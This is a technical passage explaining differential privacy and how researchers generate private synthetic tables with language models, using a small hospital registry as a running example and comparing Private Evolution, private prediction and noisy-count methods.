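Let *D* be the registry and *D′* the same registry with one patient added or removed. A randomised algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.72, so including or leaving out the 71-year-old patient from TR19 can make any given result at most about 2.72 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ.

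If the parent puts the chance that a particular six-year-old is in the registry at 10%, a published table with an epsilon of 1 could raise that estimate to at most 23%, ignoring δ. The limit is 45% for an epsilon of 2, 94% for 5 and 99.96% for 10. A table with an epsilon of 10 is still differentially private, but the guarantee would allow the parent to become almost certain that the child is in the registry.

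The allowance δ covers rare failures and must be tiny. In a table of 64 patients, an algorithm that published each patient's complete row with probability 1/64 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/64, but would expose one patient on average. The guarantee also covers only one row, as Nnona points out, so for a patient with three admissions in the table, epsilon is three times the stated value. It does not hide general patterns, such as a high death rate among patients over 70.

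Counting is the simplest case. One patient can change the number of deaths by at most 1, so the hospital can publish the 12 deaths with an epsilon of 1 by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1. The published figure will fall between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. If the hospital asks several questions about the same patients, the epsilons add up, but any further calculation that uses only the noisy answers does not add to the total.

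### Who the guarantee covers

Whoever applies differential privacy has to choose which output to protect. If a hospital pastes all 64 rows into a prompt and protects only the table it publishes, an insurer with that table learns little about any patient, but the provider has the whole registry. To limit what the provider learns, the hospital would also have to make everything it sends differentially private.

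| Method | What the model's operator receives | Does the guarantee cover the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Private few-shot generation and private prediction | Real rows | No |
| Private Evolution | Candidate rows chosen by noisy votes | Yes |
| Rows written from column names | Column names and types | Nothing to cover, if the names contain no patients' values |
| Noisy counts in the prompt | The counts | Yes |

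Every method in the table can protect the registry's records from the recipient of the synthetic rows, though rows written from column names need a further private step to resemble the registry. The table omits differentially private fine-tuning because hosted services did not offer it when researchers designed these methods.

### Noise on the output only

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for generating a few synthetic examples for a company to keep in a chatbot's prompt. It aims to protect the real records even if a user tricks the chatbot into revealing that prompt. To generate each token, the method draws a random sample of real records, divides it into groups and puts each group into a separate prompt. It averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds noise and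 keeps the token with the highest result. Each record appears in only one group, so it can shift the average only slightly.

OpenAI's GPT-3 Babbage sorted questions into six types with 50.7% accuracy when given four synthetic examples generated with an epsilon of 1. Its accuracy was 50.6% without privacy protection and 35.4% with no examples. On news articles, it was more accurate with examples it had generated from an instruction alone (68.0%) than with private examples based on real records (64.1%), so using real records did not improve accuracy in that test.

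Each of these prompts sends real records to the model's operator. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this step needs a trusted model, and suggest using an open-source model for it and sending only the synthetic examples to an untrusted provider. They ran their own tests through OpenAI's API, but this exposed no private data because their datasets were public.

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues at Google, 2024) extends the idea from a handful of examples to thousands. The method generates each synthetic record from its own fixed batch of real records. It clips the model's token scores to limit the influence of any one real record, averages them, and draws a token at random. The draw itself provides the randomness that privacy requires. The method also uses a prompt with no real data to predict obvious tokens, such as brackets and field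 names, and accepts that prediction whenever it is close enough to the average.

The saving matters for tables. For film records in JSON with an epsilon of 1, the extra prompt raised the share of output that a program could parse from 81% to as much as 96%, and raised the number of records from about 94 to 893.

Amin and colleagues promise privacy only for the synthetic output. Like the Tendency-based Logit Processor, their method needs token scores that closed APIs do not return. They could not repeat the earlier GPT-3 experiment exactly because OpenAI had cut the number of most likely tokens it returned from 100 to five. A hospital can still use private prediction with a model on its own computers, but then no provider receives the rows anyway.

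The registry is too small for this method even there. The privacy loss per token falls with the square of the batch size, and the researchers got good results with batches of 250. By their formula, with the same settings and a δ of one in a million, an epsilon of 1 allows about 120 tokens from a batch of 250. If all 64 patients form one batch, it allows about seven tokens, roughly a third of one row, not counting any privacy budget saved on obvious tokens.

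### One round of Private Evolution

Private Evolution keeps the real rows out of the prompt altogether. Lin, Gopi and colleagues introduced it for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), and they explicitly treat the API provider as untrusted. For a table, a round works like this:

1. The hospital asks the model for candidate rows, giving it only column names and general ranges.
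2. On its own computer, the hospital finds the candidate most similar to each real patient and gives that candidate one vote.
3. It adds random noise to every total and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It draws winners at random, in proportion to the noisy totals.
5. It sends the winners to the model and asks for variations, which become the next round's candidates.

Suppose the model writes eight candidates for the registry. Adding or removing a patient changes one total by 1. To hide that change with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the hospital needs normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7. The figures below are invented.

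| Candidate (age, district, laboratory value, outcome) | Votes | Noise | Noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, LS8, 290, survived | 19 | +2.1 | 21.1 |
| 44, M20, 260, survived | 14 | −3.0 | 11.0 |
| 61, BS3, 350, survived | 11 | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| 33, B13, 215, survived | 9 | +4.6 | 13.6 |
| 68, EX4, 470, died | 7 | −1.9 | 5.1 |
| 8, NE3, 140, survived | 2 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 79, SW9, 180, died | 1 | +3.3 | 4.3 |
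| 25, CF10, 590, died | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The record of the 71-year-old from TR19 counts as a vote for the candidate row describing a 68-year-old from Exeter. Without that patient, the candidate would have had six votes instead of seven, a difference the noise easily hides. The provider receives only rows its own model generated, and it cannot tell which patients the votes came from. Because the guarantee covers every intermediate set of winners, it protects patients from the provider as well as from whoever receives the final table.

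Noise also distorts the result. The one child among the candidates disappears, and the 79-year-old with one vote scores almost as high as the candidate with seven. *PE-means* (2026), a paper on clustering with Private Evolution, identifies such false votes for poor candidates as a serious problem.

Eight candidates are too few for a useful table, but adding more leaves fewer votes for each. With 128 candidates, each gets half a vote on average, while the noise stays the same. A candidate with one real vote would then be only about 1.4 times as likely to win as a candidate with none. More rounds make this worse, because keeping the same total epsilon over ten rounds requires noise of nearly 12 in each round.

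On a standard set of small photographs, the method matched the best earlier image quality with an epsilon of 0.67, where the previous method had needed 32. It was weaker on microscope images of tissue, which look nothing like the photographs its model was trained on. Classifiers trained on its output detected cancer with 80% accuracy at an epsilon of 10, compared with 91% for a model fine-tuned with differential privacy. Lin and colleagues used only models they ran themselves, but the privacy guarantee also applies to an outside provider, because its proof doesn't depend on who runs the model.

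### Gemini and the taxi data

In February 2025, Swanberg and colleagues adapted Private Evolution to tables, which required a way to measure how similar two rows are. For images, researchers use a neural network trained on public images to make this comparison, but no good equivalent exists for tables. A simple numerical distance depends on the units, so a trip's duration in seconds would outweigh its distance in miles.

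Their answer starts from the workload, the list of counting questions that users will ask of the table. Each question has a condition ψ that is 1 for a row that meets it and 0 otherwise. The distance between a real row *x* and a candidate *c* is the number of conditions on which they differ:

$$d(x,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\psi_i(x) - \psi_i(c)|.$$

The distance between a patient and a candidate depends only on what the registry's users plan to count. Suppose they will count patients who died after 65, patients in Cornwall and laboratory values above 450. The TR19 patient differs from the 68-year-old candidate only on Cornwall, but from the 79-year-old candidate on both Cornwall and the laboratory value, so the 68-year-old gets the vote.

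The experiments used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and New York taxi trips from January 2024, which were recent enough that Gemini was unlikely to have trained on them. For the taxi data, the method compared numerical columns by scaled differences within each combination of categories. Without noise, the synthetic trips moved steadily closer to the real ones over several rounds. With noise, a single round gave the best results, which means that the improvement from feedback did not justify the privacy loss.

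Even the best version did worse than two simple baselines that use no language model, although the researchers describe beating these as "the bare minimum". One baseline adds noise to the counts for each column and draws every column independently. The other answers the workload's questions directly, with added noise, and produces no synthetic rows.

### Public rows that added nothing

The researchers dropped the feedback because one round worked best. Gemini generated 131,000 rows for the Adult census table from column names and types, before any private calculation. These rows used no epsilon, and the researchers could reuse them in different methods as a stand-in for public data. They measured how accurately the result reproduced the counts for every pair of columns.

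Two of the methods work with marginals, which are tables of counts for one or more columns, such as deaths by age group.

- MST picks a set of column pairs that connects all the columns, adds noise to their counts, and fits a statistical model that agrees with the noisy counts as closely as possible. It then draws synthetic rows from that model. It needs no public data.
- JAM also has a public table. For each marginal, it decides privately whether to count the real data with noise or take the count from the public table, which has no noise but may be wrong.

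JAM with Gemini's rows had the lowest error of any practical method, ahead of MST, but it did equally well when the researchers gave it a table of uniform random values instead. JAM evidently didn't use the public rows and relied on counts of the real data, so its low error wasn't due to the language model. The researchers write that they would have reached a false conclusion without this control.

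Gemini's rows were roughly accurate for single columns but generally inaccurate for combinations of columns. The settings may be partly responsible, because the paper reports a top-k of 1. This makes a model always choose its most likely token, so repeated calls with the same prompt would return much the same rows. A more varied sample might have done better, though the later tests suggest it would not have changed the outcome.

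### Stronger models, 2025 and 2026

Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, found a better use for rows written from column descriptions. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 generate rows either directly or through a model of how the columns affect one another. They trained a classifier on these invented rows, then continued training on the real table with differential privacy. For two surveys of about 1,400 people each, training on the invented rows first helped about as much as starting with real public data from an earlier year. It helped less on a census table of 23,000 people. The invented rows were less useful for tuning generators of private synthetic data, a task closer to what the hospital wants.

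Private Evolution has improved most where researchers removed the language model. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026), Tran, Backurs and colleagues start from random rows and vary the selected ones with simple local code that adds noise to numbers and occasionally redraws a category. They compare this method with AIM, a successor to MST that chooses its marginals step by step, based on where its current model fits worst.

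In their hardest test, the label depends on whether an even or odd number of columns is positive, so it can't be predicted from only some of the columns. With five columns and an epsilon of 1, every marginal method did no better than guessing, while their method reached an AUC of 0.8. On ordinary tables, it was about one percentage point less accurate than AIM. Tran and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the finding on Gemini, and it arguably supports it, since the voting works for tables and the language model wasn't needed.

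Nnona's November 2026 paper is the most direct test of a newer hosted model. The method, CoRTeC, divides the real table into groups and publishes noisy counts that give each group's size, the share of its rows with each outcome, and the distribution of every column for each outcome. Anyone can turn these counts into synthetic rows, using either a language model that receives them in its prompt or a statistical program. A final step selects the rows that best match the counts. The provider sees only the noisy counts, so the differential privacy guarantee holds even if the provider is hostile.

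The table shows results for 300 synthetic rows based on the Adult data, with an epsilon of 2 for the three private methods. The error compares pairs of columns in the synthetic rows with the same pairs in the real table. The AUC is for a classifier trained on the synthetic rows and tested on real people's records.

| Source of the 300 rows | Error on pairs of columns | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|
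| Real people | 0.107 | 0.840 |
| CoRTeC, no language model | 0.118 | 0.862 |
| CoRTeC, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.110 | 0.838 |
| AIM | 0.122 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, column names only | 0.307 | 0.831 |

Gemini slightly improved how well the synthetic data reproduced pairs of columns, but the classifiers did better without it. When Nnona replaced the column names with neutral labels, the improvement on pairs disappeared, because it had come from Gemini's general knowledge of education and marriage. On every split of an American health survey, the open model Qwen3-14B, given the noisy counts, reproduced pairs of columns less accurately than the program with no language model.

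The 2025 conclusion still holds for tables. A language model can supply useful general knowledge, but local methods produce private tables that are as good or better. One reason to expect this to last is that even a very capable model that receives only noisy counts cannot recover the information the noise destroyed, and can only fill the gaps from its training. That training could help more on a subject the model knows well. Nnona tested only one closed model, from Google's cheaper line, on one table that the model had partly memorised, and a larger model might do better on pairs of columns. For the registry, the hospital would have to consider whether general knowledge about a rare disease holds for its own patients.

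Nnona took the list of categories in each column from the real data, and admits that the proof of the privacy guarantee then holds only if those categories are public. In the Adult table, for example, only one person has the entry "Holland-Netherlands", so including it in the list would reveal that person before any noise was added. For the same reason, the registry's counts would need to use the full national list of postcode districts.

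### Whether small tables drown in noise

Hospitals use hosted models because their tables are small, and an obvious objection is that differential privacy fails on small tables. The noise added to a count is the same size whether the table has 64 rows or 64,000, so it distorts the smaller table's counts proportionally more.

The objection is wrong for a single broad question. The noisy death count of 9 to 15 implies a death rate between 14% and 23%. With only 64 patients, chance alone leaves the disease's true death rate uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the noise added for privacy increases that uncertainty only slightly.

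A synthetic table has to preserve many statistics at once, though. With CoRTeC's settings and an epsilon of 2, each count for the registry would carry noise of about 3 on average. Twelve deaths across four age groups average three per group, so the noise would typically be as large as the count. Counts by postcode district would be unusable, because the UK has nearly 3,000 districts and about 75 empty ones would appear to have three or more patients, even if the hospital used an epsilon of 1 on that column alone. CoRTeC also drops groups whose noisy size is below 150, so it would leave out the whole registry about 98% of the time.

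Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025) give a mathematical version of the objection in *Private Evolution Converges*. For *n* records with *d* numerical columns, they prove that a version of Private Evolution has an error of at most roughly

$$d\,(n\varepsilon)^{-1/d},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With five columns, halving this bound takes 32 times as many patients, or 2,048 in place of 64. With 20 columns, it takes about a million times as many. This is a worst case, and real data with strong patterns can do much better, but it shows why adding columns hurts so much.

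Private Evolution succeeded on two small datasets, each made up of 100 photographs of a single cat. The photographs in each set resemble one another, so their votes probably gathered on a few good candidates. The registry's patients range in age from 6 to 83, so their votes are more spread out. Tran and colleagues found that their method worked best at an epsilon of 1 when it generated 10–20% as many rows as the real table has, which for the registry means between 6 and 13 synthetic patients.

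A hospital could also choose a larger epsilon, on the grounds that real attacks fall well short of the theoretical limit. With an epsilon of 2, the gap between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates can reach 0.762, but the best of Nnona's four attacks on Adult reached 0.035. That result is good evidence about those attacks on a table of 26,000 people, but much weaker evidence about a table of 64 patients, each of whom has far more influence on the counts. A hospital that relied on it would again be trusting tests instead of a proof.

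Grouping each column's values into broad categories helps more. With five age groups, a dozen regions, the year of admission and a high or low laboratory value, there are few enough counts for some to remain usable. The resulting table would reveal almost nothing about the six-year-old, because differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect it.

Schools have the same difficulty, with small classes and many measurements for each pupil. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, gave several language models noisy summaries of pupils' data and had each write a program to generate synthetic records. The records were comparable to those from a specially trained neural network and took much less work to produce. Researchers then explored the synthetic records and sent their analysis code to be run on the real ones. In a trial with four researchers,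 on average only 36% of the findings held up when tested on the real records. No noise is added to the results of these checks, so each one reveals a little more about the pupils than the stated epsilon covers.
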